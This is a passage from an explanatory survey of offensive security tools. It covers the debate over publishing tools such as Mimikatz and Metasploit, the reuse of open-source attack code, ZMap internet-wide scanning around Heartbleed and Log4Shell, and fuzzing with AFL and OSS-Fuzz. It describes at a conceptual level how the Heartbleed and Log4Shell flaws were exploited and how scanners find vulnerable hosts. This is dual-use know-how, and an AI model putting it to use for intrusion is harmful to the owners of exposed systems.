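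The best-supported explanation is that defenders got good at detecting one tool, which made it less useful to attackers, who switched to others. Legal action probably sped up the switch. Networks did not necessarily become safer as a result. The median time that intruders spent in a network before anyone noticed rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, though Mandiant attributes most of the increase to long espionage operations and to North Koreans who got jobs under false names.

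### Which public tools attackers reuse

Beacon and Mimikatz are famous, so they could give a distorted picture. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, set out to map the use of public attack tools more broadly, because people had argued about them for years with very little evidence. He worked at Intezer, a security company that keeps a large database of malware broken down into pieces of code.

For *The OST map*, Litvak took well-known open-source projects, such as Mimikatz, and compiled each one with many different settings. Compiling turns source code into a program a computer can run, and the result varies with the settings, so he could collect the patterns that each project's code could leave in a finished program. He then searched millions of malware samples for those patterns and used labels from security companies' reports to link many of the samples to known groups.

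The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) counts 80 projects that he checked in this way and 29 script-based tools that he added from published reports, or 109 in all. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129, and the difference may reflect later additions to the map.

Attackers of every kind were on it, from criminal gangs to state groups, but they were selective:

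- They most often reused libraries for memory injection, a technique for running code inside another program so that security software is less likely to notice it. Intezer found one such library in the tools of five different groups (Intezer's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* names Lazarus, Winnti, Trickbot, Ramsay and DarkHotel).
- Remote access tools, which let an operator control a computer from afar, were just as popular.
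- Mimikatz dominated among tools for moving from one machine to another.
- They seldom reused public projects for stealing credentials. Litvak thought the reason was that criminal forums offered better ones.
- They rarely used tools that took a deep understanding to operate, even powerful ones.

The finding on credential stealers is the most useful for judging the effect of publishing tools, because it bears on what attackers would have had anyway. Publishing a tool gave criminals almost nothing when they already had a better one. But many criminals adopted public code for techniques such as memory injection, presumably because it was better or cheaper than what they could get elsewhere, and in those cases publication helped them. Moore's defense of Metasploit, that criminals had their own tools, would then be true for some kinds of tool and false for others.

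Litvak acknowledged that the map is limited. It shows which groups adopted a tool but not how often they used it, and it has no equivalent for defenders. He told The Daily Swig that he lacked hard data on the benefits of such projects. He doubted that releasing remote access tools does much good, since they give an intruder nearly everything in one package.

Defenders can also use attackers' reuse of public code to detect them. Code is harder to disguise than the text inside a program, so Litvak wrote detection rules for the code of the public libraries. In June 2020 Intezer searched for programs containing one of the memory-injection libraries and found samples from Lazarus, a North Korean group, that almost no antivirus product had recognized.

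### The dispute over publishing

In 2019 Andrew Thompson of FireEye, which investigated break-ins through its Mandiant division, wrote a blog post against releasing offensive tools to everyone on the internet, though he accepted that testers need them. The post set off a long and often rude argument on Twitter that continued into 2020.

Thompson's side argued that published tools save attackers the work of developing their own. Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security strategist at FireEye, made this argument in TechRadar and added that publication gives the lowest-level criminals the abilities of a few elite groups. The security researcher Amit Serper replied that state groups deprived of a public framework would build something unknown, which defenders would find harder to recognize. daniel-infosec, in *Adding to the Dialogue*, called this the strongest objection and answered that attackers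 also have limited resources, so whatever they spend on writing tools they can't spend on something else. Litvak's map suggests that publication saves attackers work on some kinds of tool and almost none on others.

Supporters of publishing offensive tools said that testers need current tools to show clients where they are weak, and that security teams can only prepare for techniques they have seen. Bejtlich agreed that this happens regularly, but replied that most organizations are in no position to learn. He cited a 2018 survey of 3,160 organizations by the research firm Gartner, in which 35% of those with a chief information officer had no security staff. Miessler, in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, treated this as the central question. He favored publication where people can improve by facing a tool, and was open to controls where they can't, either because the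 tool is too good or because nobody is there to respond.

Scriptjunkie argued that software makers tend to add defenses against whole classes of attack only after somebody publishes a technique with a working implementation, and Mimikatz was the chief example. Bejtlich conceded that this kind of research may improve security in the medium and long term. Windows took four years to get an optional defense against Mimikatz and eleven to get a default one, which suggests how long such improvements can take.

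**Attribution.** When anyone can use a tool, finding it on a victim's computer doesn't show who put it there. Litvak found that Turla, a Russian state group, had used Metasploit for two years to gain its first foothold. If the attempt failed, Turla could withdraw and leave only traces that might have been anybody's. *Misconceptions* replied that investigators have to use other evidence, and that attackers who use common tools run a higher risk of getting caught. Intezer's discovery of the Lazarus samples is an example.

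If publishing tools does harm, toolmakers could share them only with people they trust. Opponents pointed to the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, and to the US National Security Agency, whose tools leaked onto the internet despite its resources. Scriptjunkie expected legal controls to backfire, since criminals would get the tools through whatever exceptions testers had, and only defenders would go without. daniel-infosec replied that a difficult problem may still be worth working on, and compared a possible system to medicine, where some drugs need a prescription and others don't. The cracked copies show that licensing didn't keep Cobalt Strike from all attackers, but not how many more would have used it, or how much sooner, if it had been free from the start.

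Any rule on offensive tools would have to define them. Scriptjunkie noted that antivirus products also need to hide and evade, and that a new name could turn Metasploit into a defensive product. Bejtlich conceded that drawing the line is hard and asked only that people who release a tool also release a way to detect it. Litvak proposed that authors make their tools hard to use without real understanding, or build in odd values like Delpy's ten-year tickets. Both proposals allow publication but try to shift the benefit toward defenders, and neither needs a law.

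The views of practitioners as a whole are unclear. Scriptjunkie asserted, without giving figures, that most people who release such code think sharing is best. daniel-infosec noted that a majority could be wrong, and he wanted a survey of how many organizations can respond to a new tool, and how quickly, instead.

Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, rejected a general rule and proposed questions to ask about each release. Could an average attacker manage without the tool? Is there a patch, and have people had time to install it? Would release bring a patch sooner? Can users tell whether they are affected if nobody publishes a tool? Mimikatz would have done badly on most of these in 2011, since there was no patch for users to install. It would have done well on whether release would bring a patch sooner, because Microsoft had already turned Delpy away. Caudill admitted that his test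 doesn't always settle the matter. He had once published the flaws in a piece of ransomware's encryption, which could help victims recover their files but also showed the criminals what to fix, and he still wasn't sure he had been right.

AI has since changed one assumption behind the dispute, that there is a delay between a technique's publication and its use by inexperienced attackers. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, by Patrick Fussell, who runs the company's attack-simulation team, argues that these attackers used to have to read about a technique, build a lab and fix what went wrong, which gave defenders time to prepare. Models trained on the published work shorten that delay. Fussell had long thought that sharing did more good than harm, but he now expects the most advanced work to move into invitation-only groups. He expects this to make the field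 harder for newcomers to enter and to leave security companies that built their detections from public research needing private sources.

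## Internet-wide scanners: ZMap, Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Attackers and defenders both use scanners to look for vulnerable machines before a break-in, while Mimikatz and Beacon are useful afterwards. Until 2013, scanning the whole internet from a single machine took weeks or months, so a faster scan required many machines.

### Every address in 45 minutes

IPv4, the older and still very common kind of internet address, allows for about 4.3 billion addresses, of which roughly 3.7 billion are public. To find every secure website, a scanner has to try port 443 on each public address. Nmap, the standard free scanner, records each address it has tried, waits for an answer, and may try again if none comes. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013), in *ZMap*, estimated that Nmap would need 62.5 days to cover the internet even at the fastest settings they tested. Two earlier surveys of secure websites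 had split the work among several computers. One used three for three months, and the other rented 25 for 25 hours.

ZMap, the free scanner that Durumeric and his co-authors released in 2013, needed 44 minutes on one ordinary server with a standard office connection. It is fast because it keeps almost no records. It visits addresses in random order, since going through them in numerical order could flood one network after another with probes. But it also has to reach every address exactly once without keeping a list of those it has tried. From address number $a$ it moves to

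$$a' = g \cdot a \bmod p, \qquad p = 2^{32} + 15$$

where $p$ is the smallest prime number above the number of IPv4 addresses, and $g$ is a suitable multiplier that ZMap picks anew for each scan. For a toy internet with ten addresses, take $p = 11$ and $g = 2$. Starting from 1, the order is 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, and then 1 again. Every address comes up once, and the program has to store only the multiplier, the starting point and the current position.

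ZMap also has to recognize replies to its own probes without keeping a list of the probes it has sent. It computes a code from the target's address and a secret, and puts the code in parts of the probe that affect the reply in a predictable way. It sends one probe per address and never retries, so it misses about 2% of the machines it should find. At 1.4 million probes a second, it takes about 44 minutes to probe 3.7 billion addresses.

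Durumeric and his co-authors argued in the ZMap paper that slow scanning had favored criminals, who could spread the work over hijacked computers, while researchers could not. If so, ZMap should have helped researchers more, because criminals already had a substitute. But the paper also shows how ZMap could help an attacker. On 29 January 2013 HD Moore, who created Metasploit, disclosed flaws in software for UPnP, a system that lets home devices find each other. Thirteen days later the ZMap team scanned the internet for these flaws with an add-on that had taken them four hours to write. They found 3.4 million vulnerable devices in under two hours, whereas Moore's own scans had run for five months.

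An attacker could have hijacked all 3.4 million vulnerable devices with a similar scan, because each took only one packet to take over. The researchers' scan only produced a list of devices to patch.

### Who sends the scans

Each ZMap probe carries the number 54321 in one of its header fields. Masscan, a similar scanner from Errata Security, leaves a different pattern. Researchers can therefore estimate each tool's share of scanning with a network telescope, which records the traffic sent to unused addresses. Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman did this with 5.5 million addresses in *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning* (2014). In January 2014, five months after the ZMap paper appeared, 242 of the 2,699 scans covering more than a tenth of the address space used ZMap. Of the 614 scans covering more than half, 133 used ZMap and 21 used Masscan.

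*Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) describes this early use as light and mainly academic. It was certainly light, but the evidence that it was mainly academic is weaker. The 2014 study tied only 70 of the 242 scans to universities and other identifiable researchers, all of them studying the web. Some of the other 172 may also have been research, but most large scans in that period, with any tool, came from hosting companies or from China, and usually nothing showed who was behind them.

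Ten years later, in the first three months of 2024, ZMap was the source of 35.4% of all internet-wide scan packets sent over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. Durumeric and colleagues also found that 307 of the 1,034 papers that mention ZMap relied directly on its data. But universities send little of the traffic, and none of the 100 networks that send the most belongs to a university. The largest source is Google Cloud, mostly because the security company Palo Alto Networks uses it to run a service that shows customers which of their machines are reachable from the internet. Microsoft and Rapid7 also use ZMap in similar services, and BitSight and FICO use it to rate the security of companies for their business partners.

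Many defenders benefit from these scans without running any. Censys, which began as an academic project, launched in 2015 to share scan data it had already collected, so researchers no longer had to build their own scanning systems. A count of ZMap's users would miss nearly all of them. A count of packets would overcount defenders, because companies that sell competing services scan the same addresses repeatedly.

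Griffioen and co-workers at Delft and Potsdam have no stake in ZMap, and their figures are a useful check on those of its makers. Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues (2024), in *Have you SYN me?*, used a telescope of about 71,500 addresses to record scanning for one or two months in each year from 2015 to 2024. Packets rose from 11 million to 345 million a day. The tools changed even more:

| Share of scans | 2015 | 2017 | 2020 | 2024 |
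|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZMap | 2.1% | 1.1% | 13.1% | 59% |
| Masscan | 0.5% | 0.7% | 20.5% | 0.2% |
| Nmap | 31.7% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 0.006% |
| Mirai and its descendants | – | 46.5% | 14.9% | 5.3% |

Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), infected hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar equipment in 2016. Its source code soon leaked, and other criminals built their own versions. As a result, almost half of all scans in 2017 came from code that criminals had written for themselves, and ZMap had hardly any share. ZMap's large share in 2024 came a decade after its release.

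In 2020 Masscan accounted for a fifth of scans but 81% of packets. Defensive and research organizations that openly say they scan the internet, such as Censys and universities, made up only 0.16% of the addresses that Griffioen and colleagues saw scanning, but they sent 32.6% of the packets.

The fingerprints are also becoming less reliable. Anyone can delete ZMap's 54321 from the code, and Griffioen and colleagues report that scanning organizations have stopped using the easily recognized version. The share of packets traceable to common tools fell from over 95% in early 2022 to under 40% in 2024. ZMap's true share is therefore probably higher than either study found.

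Some of the missing users are bound to be criminals. Variants of the Mirai and Medusa botnets incorporated ZMap between 2021 and 2023. In early 2024, ZMap sent 99.5% of the scan packets aimed at the control port of MikroTik routers, and earlier studies had traced scans for that port to hosting companies that tolerate crime. Telescopes, like the honeypots in the Metasploit study, also miss most targeted activity. *Scanning the Scanners* (Richter and Berger, 2019) warned that telescopes may severely underestimate it.

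Security companies probably send most of ZMap's traffic, even if hidden attackers send a lot of it. Their share of the traffic is weak evidence that they benefit most, because a company that monitors its customers' networks has to scan every day, while an attacker with a new exploit may need only one scan.

### The first two days

In late December 2013 the researcher Eloi Vanderbeken disclosed a backdoor in common home routers, including models from Linksys. It gave anyone who connected to port 32764 full control of the router. Almost nobody had scanned that port before. On 2 January, when news sites picked up the story, scanning of the port jumped, and it stayed at an estimated two billion probes a day for the rest of the month.

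Durumeric and colleagues identified several of the scanners. Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, started on 31 December, within 48 hours of the disclosure. Two academic institutions followed on 3 and 6 January, Errata Security on 7 January and Rapid7 on 22 January. Most of the other scans came from hosting companies, some of which had a reputation for ignoring complaints about criminal customers (known as bulletproof hosting). If criminals ran those scans, attackers had finished scanning the whole internet within 48 hours, about as fast as Shodan and three weeks ahead of Rapid7.

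The introduction to the 2014 study gives a shorter time, 24 hours for full scans after both the router backdoor and Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed that April. The detailed accounts of the two cases don't quite support this, since they give 48 hours for the routers and, for Heartbleed, put only the *start* of scanning from China within 24 hours. It is safe to say only that likely attackers were scanning within one or two days, and who they were is inferred from where they rented their servers.

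All the large scans for the router backdoor, apart from Shodan's, used ZMap (71%) or Masscan (29%). Large scans sent 98% of the probes, which means botnets sent very few. At least some criminals therefore seem to have preferred the new tools, even though they could have used botnets instead. Attackers gained more from the tools than the argument about hijacked computers would suggest.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt connections. To check that another computer is still there, a computer can send it a short message along with the message's length, and the other computer sends the message back. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send a tiny message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the private key that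 proves a website's identity.

OpenSSL announced Heartbleed and released a patch on 7 April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues counted 53 large scans of the HTTPS port from 27 machines in the following week, up from 29 scans from 16 machines the week before. Only five of the 27 machines had scanned that port before. ZMap and Masscan accounted for 95% of the scans. Three months earlier, most large scans had used neither, so people apparently turned to the fast tools when they were in a hurry.

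Port scans don't show whether someone is trying to steal data. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, offers more direct evidence from complete records of network traffic at research institutions in California and at a honeypot. The records contained no attempts to use the flaw before the announcement. The first came 21 hours and 29 minutes afterward, when a computer at the University of Latvia tried it on 13 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

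By the end of April there had been 5,948 attempts from 692 addresses. Two-thirds of the attempts, 3,980, came from two popular services for testing whether a server was vulnerable. Few of the rest were part of internet-wide scans. Only 11 addresses tried both the honeypot and one of the research networks that did not block scanners. Seven attackers got data out of 12 machines, not counting the honeypot, which was vulnerable on purpose.

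Some defenders had already patched their servers by then. Google, where one of the discoverers worked, had done so in March, and the hosting companies Cloudflare and Akamai had received private warnings. A researcher who scanned popular websites 22 hours after the announcement, about 40 minutes after the first recorded attack, found only five of the top 100 still vulnerable, down from at least 44. Among the top million sites, by contrast, 11% of those with encryption still had the flaw after two days, and 3.1% had it eight weeks later. Nearly all of that improvement came in the first two weeks.

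### Patching without changing the locks

Installing the Heartbleed patch was not enough. An attacker who had copied a website's private key could go on impersonating the site afterwards, so its owner also had to create a new key, get a new certificate for it, and have the old certificate revoked. Durumeric and colleagues followed the popular sites that were still vulnerable on 9 April:

- 73% of vulnerable machines had the patch within a month.
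- 10.1% of the sites replaced their certificates in that month.
- Of the sites that replaced them, 14% reused the old key, which made the new certificate worthless as protection.
- Only 19% of the sites that replaced their certificates also revoked the old ones.

About 9% of these sites had a new certificate with a new key after a month, and about 2% had also revoked the old certificate. The sample makes defenders look worse than they were, because the most careful owners had probably taken all these steps in the first two days and so were left out. Nobody knows how many keys attackers stole. Still, a scan that checked only for the flaw would have counted nearly three-quarters of the machines as fixed.

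The same researchers ran the best available test of whether scanning leads to repairs. On 24 April they used a modified ZMap to find machines that were still vulnerable. They excluded printers, cameras and other devices that owners probably couldn't patch, and looked up contacts for the rest. They split the contacts at random into two groups and emailed the first on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Just before the second group got its email, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of the second. The emails had raised the patching rate by 47%.

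Chance alone decided who got the first emails, so the emails very likely caused the difference. No comparable experiment exists for Metasploit, Mimikatz or Cobalt Strike. The measure is generous, however, because a contact with hundreds of vulnerable machines counted as having responded after fixing one. After a couple of weeks, both groups' response rates had leveled off at about 57%. All 17 contacts who answered a short survey already knew about Heartbleed, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. Their most common explanations for leaving machines vulnerable were that they didn't control the machines themselves or that their own scans had missed them.

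Defenders could also have recognized scans by their telltale signs and blocked them, but few tried. The University of Michigan, where ZMap originated, was the third-largest source of scans on the internet in early 2014, and it scanned from a small, clearly labeled set of addresses. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 0.05% of the internet's addresses were blocking Michigan's scans. More than half of the organizations blocking them had started after more than a year of daily scans.

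### Log4Shell: who came first

Log4j is free software that Java programs use to keep logs. Before a patch in December 2021, it also carried out certain instructions in the text it was logging. An attacker could send a web server a request that contained, in place of the browser's name, an instruction to look something up at an address the attacker controlled. If the server logged the browser's name, as many do, Log4j contacted that address, downloaded a program from it and ran it. This flaw, called Log4Shell, was especially hard to remove because Log4j was a hidden part of so much other software. Google estimated that the flaw affected 17,000 packages in the main public library of Java software.

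A security team at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache, the foundation behind Log4j, on 24 November. A developer posted a proposed fix on 30 November, and Cloudflare later found an attempt to exploit the flaw dated 1 December. Apache announced the flaw and released a patch on 10 December. The time to exploit was therefore minus nine days, although widespread scanning began only around the announcement. It is unclear whether the early attackers learned of the flaw from the proposed fix.

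Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2022), in *The Race to the Vulnerable*, measured scanning for Log4Shell during December and January using four network telescopes of 256 addresses each, one in the United States and three in Europe. The telescopes accepted connections, so they could record the malicious instructions themselves. GreyNoise, a commercial database, classified the senders as malicious, benign or unknown. Intent is again hard to determine, because a researcher can send the same instruction as a criminal but have it point to a server that only logs incoming connections.

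| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded scan | 9 December, 11 p.m. (UTC) | 10 December, 3 p.m. (UTC) |
| Classification | Malicious | Benign |
| Origin | A network in the United Kingdom | BinaryEdge, a company that collects data on threats |

Each side therefore came first somewhere, but this is weak evidence because each result depends on a single sender and the European telescopes were 16 hours behind the American one. A scan of the whole internet at ZMap's top speed would have reached both continents within an hour, so the first malicious sender was probably working slowly or trying only some addresses. The data are too sparse to show more than that the two sides were within a day of each other.

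The four telescopes recorded 2,023 senders, 1,516 of them only in the United States and 123 only in Europe. Activity peaked about a week after the announcement. On two days in December, the American telescope recorded more than 40,000 attempts a day, 80% of them from one address in Russia. A few days later, a second address at the same Russian company caused another spike, but the researchers lacked the evidence to call it malicious.

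Benign scanning appeared only in the first weeks. Malicious scanning continued at a much lower level, with about 100 attempts a day at the European telescopes by January and up to 2,000 at the American one. Hiesgen and colleagues wrote that researchers and security companies had started scanning quickly in Europe but soon lost interest, and urged them to keep measuring.

Attackers relied heavily on public code. More than 90% of the instructions pointed to port 1389 on the attacker's server, the default in JNDIExploit, a tool freely available on the code-sharing site GitHub. Hiesgen's team scanned the internet for that port with ZMap, checked which of the machines that answered behaved like JNDIExploit, and found 183 malicious servers. Recorded Future had used Cobalt Strike's default settings in much the same way. Hiesgen's team did not report that anyone acted on the list, for example by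 taking the servers offline.

### Four years of Log4Shell

The Bengaluru group that measured React2Shell also measured Log4Shell. Between December 2021 and October 2025, the group counted 704,407 connections carrying Log4Shell instructions at 209 addresses (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026, *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*).

Traffic peaked in 2023, two years after the patch, at about 404,000 connections, but 95% of them came from six addresses in Poland. Eight addresses in Bulgaria sent 61% of the traffic in 2024, and 24 addresses in Germany sent almost 99% in 2025. The yearly totals therefore mainly reflect the activity of a few operators and are a poor measure of how many attackers were still interested.

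The number of different senders is a better guide to persistence. It grew fairly steadily from 48 on the first day to 5,404, so new addresses kept appearing long after the news had faded, though some were probably old attackers on new servers. About 93% of the connections carried commands to run or download a program, so these were attempts to take over a machine, not tests of whether it was vulnerable. This figure also counts connections, so the same few heavy senders dominate it.

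In late 2021 and early 2022, about 72% of the instructions were in plain form. That share then fell steadily as attackers disguised the instructions to get past filters. This is indirect evidence that the filters worked, since attackers would otherwise have had no reason to disguise them. Hiesgen's European telescopes had already recorded the first disguised instruction shortly after midnight on 11 December, within a day of the announcement.

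Griffioen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They examined ten bursts of scanning that followed disclosures and found that interest usually died within weeks. Both results can be true, because the Delft telescope recorded which port a scanner tried but not what it would have sent next, and Log4Shell attacks use ordinary web ports that are always busy. Singh and colleagues recorded about 500 Log4Shell connections a day on a telescope that receives some seven million connections in total, so a count by port would miss them. For most flaws, then, the rush ends quickly, though a few attackers may carry on.

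Scanning continues because there are still vulnerable servers to find. In December 2023 *Infosecurity Magazine* reported that about 125,000 servers might still be vulnerable to Log4Shell. That is roughly one in 30,000 public addresses, too few to find by hand, but a fast scanner can try every address in an afternoon.

New vulnerable copies also keep appearing. Wen and Peng (2026), in *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software*, found that 33% of all Log4j downloads in one week, about 4.1 million, were of vulnerable versions. They don't date the week, but it was probably in 2024, more than two years after the patch, because they describe events of that year as recent. Downloads are a poor measure of how many machines are at risk, because automated systems may download the same version every time they rebuild a program, and a program can contain a vulnerable version without using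 the flawed part. Wen and Peng built their scanner because existing tools raised so many false alarms of this kind. Even so, some of those 4.1 million copies presumably ended up in programs that people put on the internet.

Slow patching across the industry gives attackers an advantage that defenders cannot remove, however fast they act on the first day. A researcher can count the vulnerable machines, publish the result and move on, but an attacker who comes back a year later can still profit, including from servers that did not exist during the first rush. After Heartbleed, emailing the owners of vulnerable machines led to a measurable number of repairs. Doing the same for Log4Shell would require years of scanning and emailing, and the benign scanners had disappeared from Hiesgen's telescopes within weeks.

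## Fuzzers: AFL and OSS-Fuzz

Fuzzers find new flaws, whereas Metasploit modules and internet scanners work on known ones. Fuzzing dates from around 1990. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test in which researchers fed random strings to 88 programs and crashed more than 24% of them.

### How AFL searches

Fuzzing with purely random input works badly on a program that checks its input first. If an image reader rejects any file whose first four bytes are wrong, a random file passes the check about once in 4.3 billion tries, so the fuzzer almost never tests the code that runs after the check.

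A fuzzer that changes one random byte at a time gets the first byte right about once in 25,600 tries. If it keeps each file that gets further into the program and makes its next changes to that file, it needs only about 100,000 tries to pass all four checks.

Researchers call this coverage-guided fuzzing, because the fuzzer keeps track of how much of the program's code its inputs have reached. The tool that made it standard was AFL (short for American Fuzzy Lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* (2022) attributes AFL's success partly to how easily researchers could run it on many programs without special preparation. The tool's own manual, Google's *american fuzzy lop*, describes a simple loop:

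1. The user supplies a few small, valid files, and AFL puts them in a queue.
2. AFL takes the next file from the queue and trims it as far as it can without changing how the program behaves.
3. It makes many altered copies of the file and runs the program on each one.
4. If a copy makes the program move between two pieces of code in a way AFL hasn't recorded before, AFL adds that copy to the queue.
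5. If a copy makes the program crash or hang, AFL saves it for the user.
6. AFL returns to step 2.

AFL tracks which code runs by inserting small markers into the program when it compiles the source code. It can also insert them into an already compiled program while that program runs, which is two to five times slower. An attacker can therefore fuzz a commercial product without its source code.

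Many dangerous errors don't cause a crash. Heartbleed, for example, made a server send back the wrong part of its memory and keep running. Developers therefore usually combine a fuzzer with sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses its memory. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) notes that Heartbleed went unfixed for two years but is now a demonstration bug for fuzzers.

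AFL also does poorly when a program encrypts its data or verifies a checksum, because almost every altered file fails the check. Someone with the source code can switch the check off in a test copy. Others have to write a program that repairs each altered file, so the software's maintainers have a small advantage here.

Turning a crash into a working attack takes much more work. AFL has a mode that starts from a crashing file and looks for other ways to reach the same crash, which helps the user judge how much control an attacker would have. Both maintainers deciding which bug to fix first and people writing exploits need to know this.

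### A free service for open-source projects

AFL was free, but open-source developers still had to find computers to run it on, rerun it whenever their code changed and sort through the crashes. Google took over most of that work when it launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016. It limited the service to projects that have many users or are critical to the world's computing infrastructure (*Announcing OSS-Fuzz*, 2016).

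Developers who join OSS-Fuzz have to write harnesses, which *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues) defines as small programs that connect the fuzzer to the project's code. OSS-Fuzz then builds the latest version of the software, by default once a day, and runs AFL and similar fuzzers on it using Google's machines. When it finds a bug, it discards duplicates, shrinks the input that triggers the bug, and reruns that input on older versions to find which change caused it. OSS-Fuzz sends the developers a private report, later reruns the input to confirm that the bug is gone, and publishes the report 30 days after the fix or 90 days after the discovery, whichever comes first.

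Google's announcement gives an example from FreeType, a library that displays text on more than a billion devices. OSS-Fuzz found a memory error a few hours after a developer changed the code, a maintainer fixed it, and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the repair, all within a day.

OSS-Fuzz had found 150 bugs in trials before its launch. Five months after the launch, it covered 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). Kato and colleagues count 1,320 projects in August 2025, and *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) reports a running total of more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs.

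### Five days or 324 days

Two large studies of OSS-Fuzz reports seem to disagree about how quickly it catches bugs. Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 bugs reported in 316 projects between May 2016 and October 2020. They found a median of 5 days from a bug's introduction to its detection, and 5.3 days from detection to a confirmed fix. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) examined 44,102 reports published by March 2022 and found a median of 324 days from introduction to fix, but only 2 days from detection to fix.

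The gap arises mainly because the two studies date a bug's introduction differently. Ding and Le Goues used OSS-Fuzz's own estimate, which comes from running the input that triggers the bug on older versions and so depends on OSS-Fuzz's record of them. Keller and colleagues searched each project's full history for whoever wrote the faulty lines, which could have been written years before the project joined OSS-Fuzz. Of the bugs they traced to an origin, 47% were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. For those bugs, the 324 days includes time before the project used OSS-Fuzz.

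Keller's method has weaknesses too. It could measure the lifespan of only 8,048 bugs, and the last person to edit a faulty line didn't necessarily make it dangerous. The two studies also define a fix differently, which probably explains most of the difference between 2 and 5.3 days. Keller and colleagues measured the time until a developer wrote the repair, while Ding and Le Goues measured the time until OSS-Fuzz confirmed it.

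*Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (Zhu and Böhme, 2021) supports the idea that OSS-Fuzz first clears a backlog of bugs and then mostly catches newly introduced ones. It found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of about 23,000 bugs. A project that has just joined gets two or three reports a day, and the rate later settles at three or four a week. It also found that the chance that a report concerns a recent change rises from 20% for the first bug to 92% after a few hundred.

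Fuzzing doesn't seem to lead developers to make fewer mistakes, though. Keller and colleagues found that bug reports became less frequent over time in 95% of projects. When they left out bugs that predated a project's use of OSS-Fuzz, the share fell to 52%, about what chance would produce.

Some new vulnerabilities also go undetected for much longer than five days. Kato and colleagues point out that running a fuzzer every day doesn't make its search faster, so a bug that takes a very large number of tries to trigger can still survive for months. They tried to predict the days when a project was likely to have introduced a vulnerability, so that OSS-Fuzz could fuzz the code more heavily afterward. In a simulation with 968 vulnerabilities, their best strategy needed about 92 extra fuzzing sessions for each vulnerability it caught, compared with 172 for a simple rule that made no predictions.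 OSS-Fuzz also can't fuzz code that fails to build, and they cite a study in which 9.4% of its builds failed.

### The maintainers' advantage

Maintainers can fuzz code before they release it, so an attacker who fuzzes the released version finds only the bugs that remain. If OSS-Fuzz finds a bug within hours and a developer fixes it the same day, no released version contains the bug and nobody has to install a patch. This avoids the slow patching that kept Log4Shell profitable for attackers for years. Judging by the medians, a typical new bug is found and fixed within about ten days, probably before many projects' next release.

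A repair to the source also benefits everyone who uses later copies of the software. A repair to FreeType, for example, goes into every later copy, including those inside products whose makers have never run a fuzzer. By contrast, each organization had to get its defenses against Mimikatz separately, through a security product or a Windows setting.

Google pays for the machines that run OSS-Fuzz. By 2020 it had more than 25,000, including those that fuzz its own software. Criminals have to find their own machines, and they have to write a harness for any target whose project hasn't published one.

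None of this applies to the backlog of bugs that were already in released software when a project joined OSS-Fuzz. People who have installed that software still need the patch. Nearly half of the bugs in Keller's sample were in this backlog.

### What the bug counts leave out

Nobody knows how much attackers fuzz. Honeypots and network telescopes recorded how attackers used Metasploit and ZMap, but a fuzzer runs on the attacker's own computer and sends nothing to the victim. An attacker who finds a bug this way also has good reason to keep it secret. Nobody can therefore say whether attackers or defenders used AFL first, or how much of its use each side accounts for, so the case that it favored defenders has to rest on what defenders achieved with it.

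OSS-Fuzz also publishes information that attackers could use. Its public coverage reports show which parts of a project's code the fuzzers have reached and which they have missed. If a bug isn't fixed within 90 days, its report becomes public, along with an input that triggers the bug. Ding and Le Goues found 5,148 such bugs, 22% of their sample, which had been unfixed for a median of 437 days.

*Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites the same study as showing that 10% of bugs miss the deadline. That figure covers only the bugs that developers eventually fixed. With unfixed bugs included, about 29% missed the deadline. But just over half of the unfixed bugs were flaky, meaning that the input didn't trigger them reliably, and some of those may not have been real faults. Developers left 12% of reproducible bugs unfixed.

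Most of the bugs would be of little use to an attacker. In Ding and Le Goues's sample, 52% mainly made the program crash or run out of time or memory. Another 14% could leak data from memory, and 2% let an input write to memory where it shouldn't, the kind of bug most likely to let an attacker take over a machine. Developers fixed these in a median of 2.8 days. OSS-Fuzz labeled 21% of the bugs in Keller's study as security problems. The total of 50,000 bugs is therefore much larger than the number of attacks OSS-Fuzz prevented, and the 13,000 vulnerabilities include many that nobody has shown to be exploitable.

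Attackers also exploit kinds of flaws that ordinary fuzzers miss. Keller and colleagues compared the bugs OSS-Fuzz found with the vulnerabilities that the same projects had publicly disclosed, and only 9.2% of the bugs were of a matching type. In Log4Shell, for example, Log4j was working as designed when it looked up an address and ran the code it found there, so a fuzzer that watches for crashes and memory errors would not have detected the flaw.

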